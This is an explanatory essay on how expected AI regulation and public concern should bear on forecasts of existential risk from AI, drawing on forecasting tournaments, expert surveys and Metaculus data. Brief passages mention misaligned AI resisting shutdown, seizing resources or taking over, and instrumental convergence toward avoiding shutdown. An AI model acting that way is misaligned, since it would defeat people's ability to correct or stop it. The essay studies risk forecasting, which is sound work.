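# Should expected AI regulation and public concern lower forecasts of existential risk?

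## What an existential-risk forecast states and what it assumes about policy

An existential-risk forecast is the probability that a person or group gives to an existential catastrophe before some date. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Researchers have published such forecasts for asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They have also published many for artificial intelligence, where people informally call the probability their "p(doom)".

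The concern about AI centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the work that people do. Some researchers think that developers could build such a system without being able to give it the goals they intend, and that it might then resist shutdown or take resources that people need to live. Others worry more about a small group using it to seize power. Neither has happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to use and must rely on arguments about the technology and about what people will do. Governments can regulate AI, companies can hold systems back, and voters can press for both. Some forecasters have cut their estimates sharply after news of such actions, some slightly and some not at all. Whether they were right depends first on what they had already assumed in their earlier estimates.

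### The event, the cause and the date

A bare figure such as 10% means little until the forecaster adds which event, from which cause, by which date.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, collapse without recovery and inescapable dystopia. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a much narrower definition, under which AI had to cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, records several of the participants' arguments about that threshold. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Participants argued that an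 AI would have little reason to hunt such people down. This is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but not to doubt that humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

A forecast also needs to specify the cause of the catastrophe. Ord gave his AI figure for "unaligned artificial intelligence", but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he did not spell out what the phrase covers. It could include systems that pursue their own goals, try to obey but make catastrophic mistakes, faithfully serve a malicious owner, serve values humanity would reject on reflection, or do harm indirectly, for instance by upsetting nuclear deterrence. Which of these the estimate includes determines which policies should affect it. An effective law against malicious use should lower an estimate that includes malicious owners, but leave one that covers only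 systems pursuing their own goals largely unchanged.

The AI experts in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. They therefore placed most of the risk after 2050, under governments not yet elected.

### Forecasts and warnings

An unconditional forecast is the probability of an event, all things considered, including whatever people will do to prevent it. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event if something else happens, such as a law passing.

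The tournament's organisers collected both kinds of forecast, though the condition concerned technology, not law. In a survey after the tournament, they asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. With AGI assumed, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question did not define extinction or name AI as the cause, so some of the rise may come from the wording. It also excluded scenarios in which AGI arrives after 2070 or never, so the higher figures don't imply that the forecasters changed their minds.

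A warning is in effect a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, with that condition left unsaid. If an engineer warns a town that its dam will fail next winter, and the town repairs the dam and it holds, the engineer was not wrong. But estimating the odds of a flood would also have required estimating how likely the town was to make the repair. People who hear "AI will probably kill us" often cannot tell whether the speaker means it all things considered or only if things go on as they are. Speakers can confuse the two as well. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes on the psychology of forecasting, coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming. A forecaster with this bias presents something closer to a warning as an unconditional forecast.

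### A weighted sum over policy futures

A policy response is the set of laws, orders, treaties, agencies and company commitments that people adopt because of AI risk. Divide the possible policy responses, including none at all, into futures F₁, F₂, … Fₙ, such that exactly one of them will come about. Write C for an existential catastrophe by the chosen date. Probability theory then gives

P(C) = P(F₁) × P(C | F₁) + P(F₂) × P(C | F₂) + … + P(Fₙ) × P(C | Fₙ)

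where P(Fᵢ) is the probability of a policy future and P(C | Fᵢ) is the risk in that future. The unconditional forecast is an average of the risks, with each policy future weighted by its probability.

For example, suppose a forecaster considers three futures. Governments adopt no binding rules (probability 50%, risk 20%), a patchwork of national rules (probability 35%, risk 10%), or an international regime that they enforce (probability 15%, risk 4%). Multiplying each probability by its risk gives 10%, 3.5% and 0.6%, which add up to a forecast of 14.1%. A second forecaster has no technical disagreement with the first and assigns the same risk to each future, but she is more hopeful about politics and swaps the first and last probabilities, which lowers the forecast to 8.5%.

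Every unconditional forecast includes an assumption about policy, whether or not the forecaster states it. A forecaster who claims to ignore politics is in practice assuming a single future, usually one in which current policy continues, so the forecast is conditional on that future.

The total also doesn't show what a forecaster assumes about regulation. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%. One thinks regulation has a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk from 15% to 5%. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of happening and would cut the risk from 19% to 9%.

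Published estimates suggest that risk can differ greatly between futures. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of effort and institutional buy-in and gave a probability of AI takeover for each. These range from 7% under Plan A, which has the most of both, to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. With those estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall forecast by 6.8 points. The estimates are for takeover, and Greenblatt has elsewhere put the chance of literal human extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%. His plans also depend on effort inside AI companies as much as on law. Still, someone who accepts a range that wide cannot give an overall forecast without a fairly definite opinion about how institutions will behave.

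A development is "already counted" in a forecast if the forecaster allowed for it before it happened. A forecast moves causally when people's actions change the risk, and evidentially when forecasters learn that the risk was different than they thought. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might provoke a policy response. It can move a forecast evidentially, because forecasters may learn from it that AI systems are more dangerous than they believed, and causally, because governments may act in response.

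### How far the published estimates differ

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks in question, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with money at stake. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for the long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

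| Who | When | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 2022 | the same | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 2022 | the same | 2100 | 12% |
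| Toby Ord | 2020 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | about 2120 | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders (median) | February 2026 | extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The two tournament groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about eight, although both groups answered the same question after months of contact. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for confirmation of what they already thought, which is easier when no result will show who was wrong. Selection probably also widens the gap, since about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading risk.

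Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different sample probabilities. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament did not test this.

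Hadshar reports that some tournament participants argued that governments would regulate AI in a way that reduced the risk, and others argued that they would not. The success of regulation looks like a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate of the main risk. The tournament included no questions about the risk under different policies, so its medians reflect a mixture of these opinions that nobody can now separate. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

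The 2026 figure comes from people much closer to the subject, who attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential-risk work. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The mean estimate was 34%, the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. Disempowerment accounted for much of the estimated risk, but respondents defined it differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it. The respondents are also far from a random sample of experts, since most had presumably judged the risk to be serious before they made it their job.

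When the organisers asked those respondents which fields most deserved significantly more resources, the top choices included advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while only 15% picked technical safety research. These choices are hard to explain unless the respondents thought the risk depends on policy. But the organisers did not ask what future policy they had in mind when they estimated the risk.

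### What Ord allowed for

Ord is unusual in stating what he assumed about humanity's response to the risks. In *The Precipice*, he put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all sources. These estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and begin to take the risks very seriously. He considered the usual alternative, which assumes that concern and spending stay at their current level, but rejected it as misleading because it would overstate the chance of a catastrophe.

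Ord wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and expected people to remove one before the trigger is pulled. That puts the total risk at about 1 in 3 without a response and 1 in 6 with the response he expected. The comparison covers all risks together, so doubling the AI estimate to 1 in 5 assumes that AI risk rises in proportion to the total, which Ord did not claim.

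The two totals are consistent with the weighted sum. If Ord had been sure of a serious response, the risk given that response would be 1 in 6. If he instead gave business as usual a probability of one quarter, the risk in the remaining futures would have to average 1 in 9 to give the same total. He did not publish the weights, but anyone who treats his 1 in 10 as a business-as-usual figure and lowers it because governments have begun to act counts that response twice. Ord's condition for a lower number was that humanity do better than he expected.

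He also warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means about 3% to 30%. The factor-of-two difference he attributes to humanity's response is within that margin. With estimates this coarse, a forecaster may notice a good deal of policy news and have no reason to change the published figure. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord called the AI picture mixed and gave no new number.

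### The events of 2023

People arguing about whether to revise these forecasts often cite four events of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, spoke publicly of their deep concern. Later that month, as Ord recounts, they and many other prominent people in AI signed a short statement saying that addressing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the US government. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28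 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. Around the same time the United States and the United Kingdom each launched a national AI safety institute.

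## Experts who lowered their estimates in spring 2023

The best-documented case of forecasters revising their estimates on policy grounds is in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them argue and forecast from 1 April to 31 May 2023. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and the statement on extinction risk appeared as it was ending. Participants recorded their estimates at the start and the end, and most of those who changed them wrote down why.

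### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned experts

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them. The organisers expected the concerned participants to put the risk above 10%, though three gave initial estimates of 10% or less.

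The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks, and each held a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a closing survey, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so the organisers doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason for the disagreement.

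The study's central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Ord's. It would exclude a future in which AI systems run the world and billions of people live on without any say in it.

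The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them and none raised them. The six gave these reasons:

| First estimate | Last estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing concern had made coordination and a slowdown more likely |
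| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | A historical comparison with the extinction of other human species looked less bleak |
| 21% | 18% | The first estimate had left out regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

The groups therefore moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' arguments seem to have contributed little to this. The six estimates fell by 55 percentage points in total. The three participants who cited policy account for 38 of those points, including 30 from one participant.

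The group's median would have stayed at 25% if one participant, who was in the middle of the group both times, had not lowered their estimate from 25% to 20%.

### The three revisions that cited policy

Rosenberg and colleagues say that these three participants cited "policy responses", but none cited an existing law. One cited a change in attitudes, another how seriously people were reacting, and the third a possible future law.

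One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% after becoming more hopeful that people would coordinate to slow or stop research on more capable AI. This hope came from a shift in public awareness and in the "Overton window", the range of policies people consider politically acceptable. The participant saw that shift as culminating in the statement on extinction risk.

Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of the risks in two possible futures, one with coordination and one without. Raising the probability of coordination lowers the forecast by that increase multiplied by the difference in risk between the two futures. Because that difference can't exceed 100 percentage points, the participant must have raised the probability of coordination by at least 30 points if hope of coordination explains the whole 30-point revision. With a risk of 80% without coordination and 10% with it,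 the probability would have to rise from about 29% to about 71%.

That is a lot to infer from two months of public worry, several months before the US executive order and the Bletchley summit. The participant wrote that the revision was only "partially driven" by these hopes, so their effect may have been smaller, but the published note doesn't give the other reasons.

The second participant lowered their estimate from 25% to 20% because people's response to the risk "exceeded my (fairly high) expectations". The original 25% therefore already allowed for a good deal of concern, and only the unexpected part of the response lowered it. Of the three participants, this one came closest to separating new evidence from what the estimate already included. The published note doesn't record which reactions the participant had expected, so readers can't judge how large the surprise was.

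The third participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and about what society would do to prevent a catastrophe. "I did not really include this as part of my original model," the participant wrote, adding that the EU and the US now seemed somewhat likely to adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the risk. News may have prompted the change, but the participant could have made it a year earlier by noticing that the 21% largely left out society's response, which made it closer to a warning than to an unconditional forecast.

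The participant who added regulation to the model can make that correction only once, and it gives other forecasters a reason to lower their estimates only if they had also left regulation out. The revisions to 30% and 20% are at least claims about what happened in the spring of 2023, so someone who watched the same events could agree or disagree with them.

### The other revisions

The participant who went from 65% to 55% may not have become more optimistic. They explained in their note that an AI might take over without killing everyone, at least at first, and tentatively gave that outcome a 10% chance. Adding this to the new estimate brings the total back to 65%, so the revision is no reason for optimism if a permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, as it would for Ord.

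Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Three of the skeptics mentioned regulation or expert warnings, which moved their estimates in different directions.

- One skeptic ended at 2%, down from 3%. This participant had first raised part of the estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The later and larger change came from expecting regulation to restrict open-source work, which the participant credited with the recent advances. On this view regulation lowers the risk by making the technology stagnate, whether or not it makes any system safer.
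- Another went from 0.1% to 0.12%, in part because AI tools might become so useful that people could not live without them and would be less willing to regulate them.
- A third went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after getting a better sense of how much risk Geoffrey Hinton and other developers of the technology saw in it.

The participant who had started at 60% halved their estimate partly because they took expert alarm as a sign that people would act. The skeptic doubled theirs partly because they took the same alarm as a sign that the danger was greater than it had seemed. A forecaster could reasonably draw both conclusions.

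The remaining skeptics mostly revised their estimates for reasons unrelated to the news. One raised an estimate because 77 years is a long time, and another doubled one because most other participants had gone higher. A third, who had started at one in a hundred million, guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it was probably too low already.

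### How much weight three people can bear

Three participants are too few to show how experts in general respond to policy news. The organisers, with the funder's help, had also chosen the group for its members' views. People chosen for their high estimates tend to give somewhat lower ones when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between, because some were more pessimistic than usual the first time. This could explain part of the fall.

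We also have only the participants' own word for why they changed their estimates. They had spent two months talking to intelligent people who thought the risk was a hundred times smaller than they did. Someone who had become less sure of the case for AI risk might find it more comfortable to credit the news than an opponent, perhaps without noticing. To separate the two influences, the organisers would have needed a control group of similar experts who followed the news but never met the skeptics. The closest comparison is with the five concerned participants who went through the same events and debates but did not change their estimates. Those estimates ranged from 9% to 35%, so these five were not just the most or the least worried members of the group. The appendix gives no reasons for their decisions, and they may have expected the reaction or thought it would achieve little.

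Rosenberg and colleagues point out a further inconsistency. When asked about particular policies, the concerned forecasters often did not expect their adoption to change their estimates much, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially when policymakers merely paid more attention. These forecasters may have seen the change in attitudes as a sign of many future policies, which would matter more than any single one. Or they may have overreacted to a dramatic few weeks. The study did not follow them afterwards, so we can't tell whether the revisions lasted.

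The direction of the change does not necessarily make it more credible. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that AI safety researchers have more reason than superforecasters to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. On that argument, a safety researcher who lowers an estimate is going against self-interest. But people who have spent years trying to alert the world also have a motive to believe that it has listened.

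### The objection that the numbers are unreliable

A more basic objection is that none of these people had a reliable number to revise. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They examine the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic.

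The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes replace similar cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have observed, because the system is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

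That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record doesn't make their estimates of very small risks trustworthy. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts. A person could therefore overstate tiny risks by a large factor and still have an excellent record.

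This argument applies more to estimates near 0.1% than to those near 25%. But track records have not helped to choose between the two levels either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored participants on the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers became known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025, when it did. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

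Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked for them. The public's estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the second version of that survey asked the same sample of college graduates to complete the phrase "1 in X" and showed them examples of known odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median for extinction caused by AI also fell, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The organisers introduced the new format and the examples together, so it is unclear which caused the drop. The new version reduced both estimates by a factor of more than 500,000, while the largest policy-driven revision in the 2023 study halved one person's estimate.

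The effect on experts and superforecasters is probably much smaller, but it may not be negligible. One skeptic in the 2023 study worked through a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that break the path to catastrophe into steps. The resulting probability was about one hundredth of the skeptic's direct estimate. The skeptic attributed the gap partly to having hedged upwards, and lowered the direct estimate from 0.2% to 0.1%.

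Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into the field, and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This fits their suspicion, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, but it fits equally well with the view that learning about the problem makes people worry.

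### Direction and reasons

The objection is strong against treating 20% as a measurement, but less so against comparing one person's estimates over time. Each participant in the 2023 study answered the same question at the start and the end, so a bias from the wording or from a gloomy temperament would have affected both answers in much the same way and should largely cancel out when they are compared. Some participants reread the definition or changed their method along the way, which makes the comparison less reliable, but they usually said so in their notes.

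Other people can assess a reason without accepting the number attached to it. They can look at evidence on whether the EU and the US are likely to adopt rules, and on whether those rules would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can ask whether they left out regulation, as the participant did in the 21% estimate. If they did, the sensible correction is proportional. The participant cut the estimate by a seventh, and the same cut would lower 2% to about 1.7%. This assumes that regulation would prevent the same share of the risk in both people's models, which may not be true if one fears misuse and the other fears systems that nobody can control.

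Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this. They ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They also suspect that hardly any evidence can change people's beliefs about AI risk, which the three policy revisions seem to contradict. But those participants cited evidence about how people were responding. They had learned nothing new about whether a superintelligent AI is possible or controllable, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main uncertainties. The size of the revisions is also hard to defend. The participant who went to 30% explained in a note why they lowered their estimate, but not why they stopped at 30% instead of 50%.

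Even an accurate forecast could mislead a government that used it carelessly. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone is sure that a mission will deflect it, the probability of a catastrophe is close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. The participant who went from 60% to 30% did so because they hoped people would slow AI research. A government that decided against slowing research because of the lower figure would remove the reason for the revision.

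## How much a forecast should move when regulation was already expected

In spring 2023, three of the concerned experts lowered their estimates because people were taking AI risk more seriously or seemed likely to regulate it. When governments acted that autumn, a much larger group of forecasters hardly seems to have reacted. A little over a week after the US executive order and the Bletchley summit, Ulrik Horn looked at four questions about AI risk on Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up. He saw no significant fall in the forecast risk and thought it might even have gone up.

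In the forum post reporting this, Horn wrote that he would naively have expected the announcements to reduce the risk a good deal. He now suspected that they were a tiny first step and that his enthusiasm had followed the press coverage. He warned readers not to rely on his observation, because he had only looked by eye at the last stretch of each graph, where he could not make out daily changes, and might have missed something.

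### Why the forecasts might not have moved

A reader replied that Horn should keep his optimism and trust Metaculus less. The reader doubted that forecasters had already expected so much government concern, and pointed to Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, which argues that society will respond to the danger. But the reader also offered four possible explanations in the forecasters' defence. They might have expected governments to get involved and fail. They might need more time to update. A quirk in the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how a question comes out, might have kept their forecasts from reflecting their optimism. Or more pessimistic people might have joined the questions and hidden a fall in the existing forecasters' estimates.

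A fifth possibility is that the measures achieved little, as Horn suspects. Someone with access to the individual forecasts could tell most of these possibilities apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters had already counted on government action | High forecasts for such action before October 2023, and rising risk estimates whenever an expected measure fell through |
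| They were slow to revise | A fall over the following weeks, led by the most active users |
| The resolution criteria got in the way | A fall on questions about the same risk with different wording |
| New forecasters hid a fall | A fall among people who forecast both before and after the announcements |
| The measures achieved little | No fall even among people whom the announcements surprised |

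*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) provides some evidence that forecasters had not expected the autumn's measures. During two days of scenario planning, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters and a group of subject experts thought meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely in the near term. The report appeared in May 2023, five and a half months before the executive order. But the Pro Forecasters are only a small part of the site's users, and they might not have considered the order meaningful action.

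The estimates had also been rising for some time. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who wrote Metaculus's main series of catastrophe questions, gives figures for 24 September 2023, five weeks before the executive order. Forecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 6.16%, up from 3.06% in June 2022. For a disaster that goes on to kill at least 95%, the estimate had risen from 1.56% to 3.39%. If the estimates were still rising in November, good news that lowered them by a few tenths of a point would have made them look flat. To detect that effect, Horn would have needed to know how much the estimates would have risen without the news.

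### Today's forecast and the average of later ones

Horn should have expected no fall on average, because the rules of probability require today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later, each weighted by how likely one is to hold it. A forecaster at 10% who expects to average 8% next year already has reason to lower her forecast, so she should be at 8% now.

A forecaster can still predict which way their forecast will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. These possible changes average to zero, so she has no reason to change her forecast before she opens the newspaper.

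The same rule applies to regulation. Suppose several forecasters agree that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 14% without effective regulation and 8% with it, and disagree only about how likely such regulation is. One of them gives it a 70% chance, so her forecast is 70% of 8% plus 30% of 14%, or 9.8%. If effective regulation arrives, her forecast falls 1.8 points to 8%. If it becomes clear that such regulation will never arrive, her forecast rises 4.2 points to 14%.

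| Chance given to regulation | Forecast today | If regulation arrives | If it fails to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% | falls 4.8 points | rises 1.2 points |
| 70% | 9.8% | falls 1.8 points | rises 4.2 points |
| 95% | 8.3% | falls 0.3 points | rises 5.7 points |

If p is the chance of regulation and D is how much regulation lowers the risk (here 6 points), the forecast falls by (1 − p) × D if regulation happens and rises by p × D if it doesn't. These changes always cancel when weighted by their probabilities. At 70%, for instance, the weighted fall is 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 points and the weighted rise is 0.3 × 4.2 = 1.26 points.

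All three forecasters in the table agree on how effective regulation is, but when it arrives, one lowers her estimate by 4.8 points and another by 0.3. Someone who saw only the revisions might conclude that they disagree about whether regulation works.

Horn wondered whether prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, could measure how much risk a new organisation or achievement removes. They could do this only if we also knew how likely traders had thought that development was. If traders had given it a 70% chance, a 1.8-point fall in the forecast implies that it removes 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6 points of risk, because the price already included 70% of the effect. If nobody had expected it, the same fall implies that it removes only 1.8 points.

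### News that arrives in pieces

Most policy news only changes the chance of effective regulation. In the example, a speech or committee vote that raises this chance from 70% to 80% lowers the forecast from 9.8% to 9.2%. If later news raises the chance to 90% and then to 100%, each step lowers the forecast by another 0.6 points, for the same total of 1.8 points. The forecast may therefore need no further change when a president signs the law.

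*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a review of forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, predicts that forecasts will fall when governments sign a useful treaty, or earlier if forecasters see the signature coming. Someone who looks only at the week after the signature could therefore miss the whole effect. Horn's test had this weakness, since the British government had announced the Bletchley summit months before it took place. A better test would look at the days when the chance of a measure changed most, which may include the day somebody first proposed it.

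Forecasters also need to raise their estimates when regulation becomes less likely. They can easily miss these changes, because a bill's passage makes the news, while a bill can die quietly when a committee never schedules a vote. Suppose the 70% forecaster takes off 0.6 points each time a promising bill raises the chance of regulation to 80%, but doesn't notice when the bill stalls and the chance slips back. After five such bills, her forecast is 6.8%. Regulation is no more likely than when she started, yet her forecast is now below the 8% she thinks would remain even if regulation were certain.

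### How likely a large revision can be

The same rule limits how likely a large change can be. According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will grow to x times its present size. So the chance of doubling can't exceed 50%, and the chance of a tenfold rise can't exceed 10%. A forecaster at 1% who thinks there is a 60% chance that she will later be at 2% breaks this limit. Even if she would drop to zero in every other case, her later forecasts would average 1.2%, so she should not be at 1% today.

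Carlsmith was writing mainly for skeptics, whose estimates could rise by the largest factor. Some people used to say their estimates would stay below 1% until experts started to worry. He asks how likely they had thought it was that experts would start to worry. If they had thought it fairly likely, their estimates should have been higher before any expert spoke. He also applies the limit to people who are almost sure of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

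When an estimate of risk is small, a fall can be much more predictable than a rise. If the estimate halves from 10% to 5%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe grows only from 90% to 95%. A forecaster can therefore consistently think the halving is up to 90/95, or almost 95%, likely. At that limit, she would have to expect the remaining cases to leave her certain of catastrophe, which is mathematically possible. Someone who expects governments to act can therefore think her estimate will probably fall, as long as she also expects a much larger rise if they don't.

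The limit is tighter at higher estimates. The participant in the 2023 study who went from 60% to 30% raised their estimated chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 40% to 70%. Before the study, this person could have given at most a 57% chance (40/70) to such a drop, and only if every other outcome would have left them certain of catastrophe. If the worst news would have raised their estimate only to 80%, the limit is 40%. So either the events of spring 2023 were a surprise, or the first estimate had left something out.

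### When a predictable revision is a mistake

Some forecasters can reasonably expect to become more worried even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith gives an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. You therefore expect not to see a sign. If you don't see one, your estimate of the risk will rise to 10%, although you will probably survive.

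Many people are unsure whether anyone will build AGI by some date, and give a small chance of catastrophe if someone does. Their risk estimates should rise as AGI becomes more likely, and fall again only after the danger has passed. These estimates can therefore rise for years even while the policy news is good. This would also explain Horn's flat graphs, if evidence that AGI was close had offset the effect of the government announcements.

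A predictable change in a forecast is a mistake when the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probability, don't average out to the present one. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". She would put the risk at 50% if it were and at 10% if it weren't, so her forecast should be 42%. But the model is years away and doesn't feel real, so she guesses that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, and she reports 18%. When the model arrives and impresses her as she expected, she jumps to 50%. She had already predicted most of what she learned, so most of the jump corrects her earlier failure to take her own prediction seriously.

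Forecasters can make the same mistake about governments. A forecaster might say, if asked, that effective regulation has a 70% chance, but be unable to really picture a government restricting AI. She puts the risk at 13%, though by her own figures it should be 9.8%. When regulation arrives, she drops to 8%. Only 1.8 points of that five-point fall are a response to the event, and the other 3.2 correct her earlier overestimate.

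Carlsmith made an error of this sort. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he faced a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate, though in 2021 he should have given less than a 50% chance to a change that large. He says he may have received new evidence in between, but suspects he was just wrong.

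His advice in such cases is to say "oops" and move to the better number at once. A forecaster who finds she left out regulation should not shrink the correction to protect her earlier reasoning. The participant in the 2023 study who went from 21% to 18% acknowledged doing roughly this.

A long run of revisions in one direction is also suspicious. Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so a skeptic who keeps growing more worried has probably missed something (the waterfall is an exception). Similarly, a forecaster who substantially cuts her forecast after every new law probably expected too little from governments at the start, which Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. Or, like the forecaster with the five stalled bills, she may have stopped raising her forecast when laws fail.

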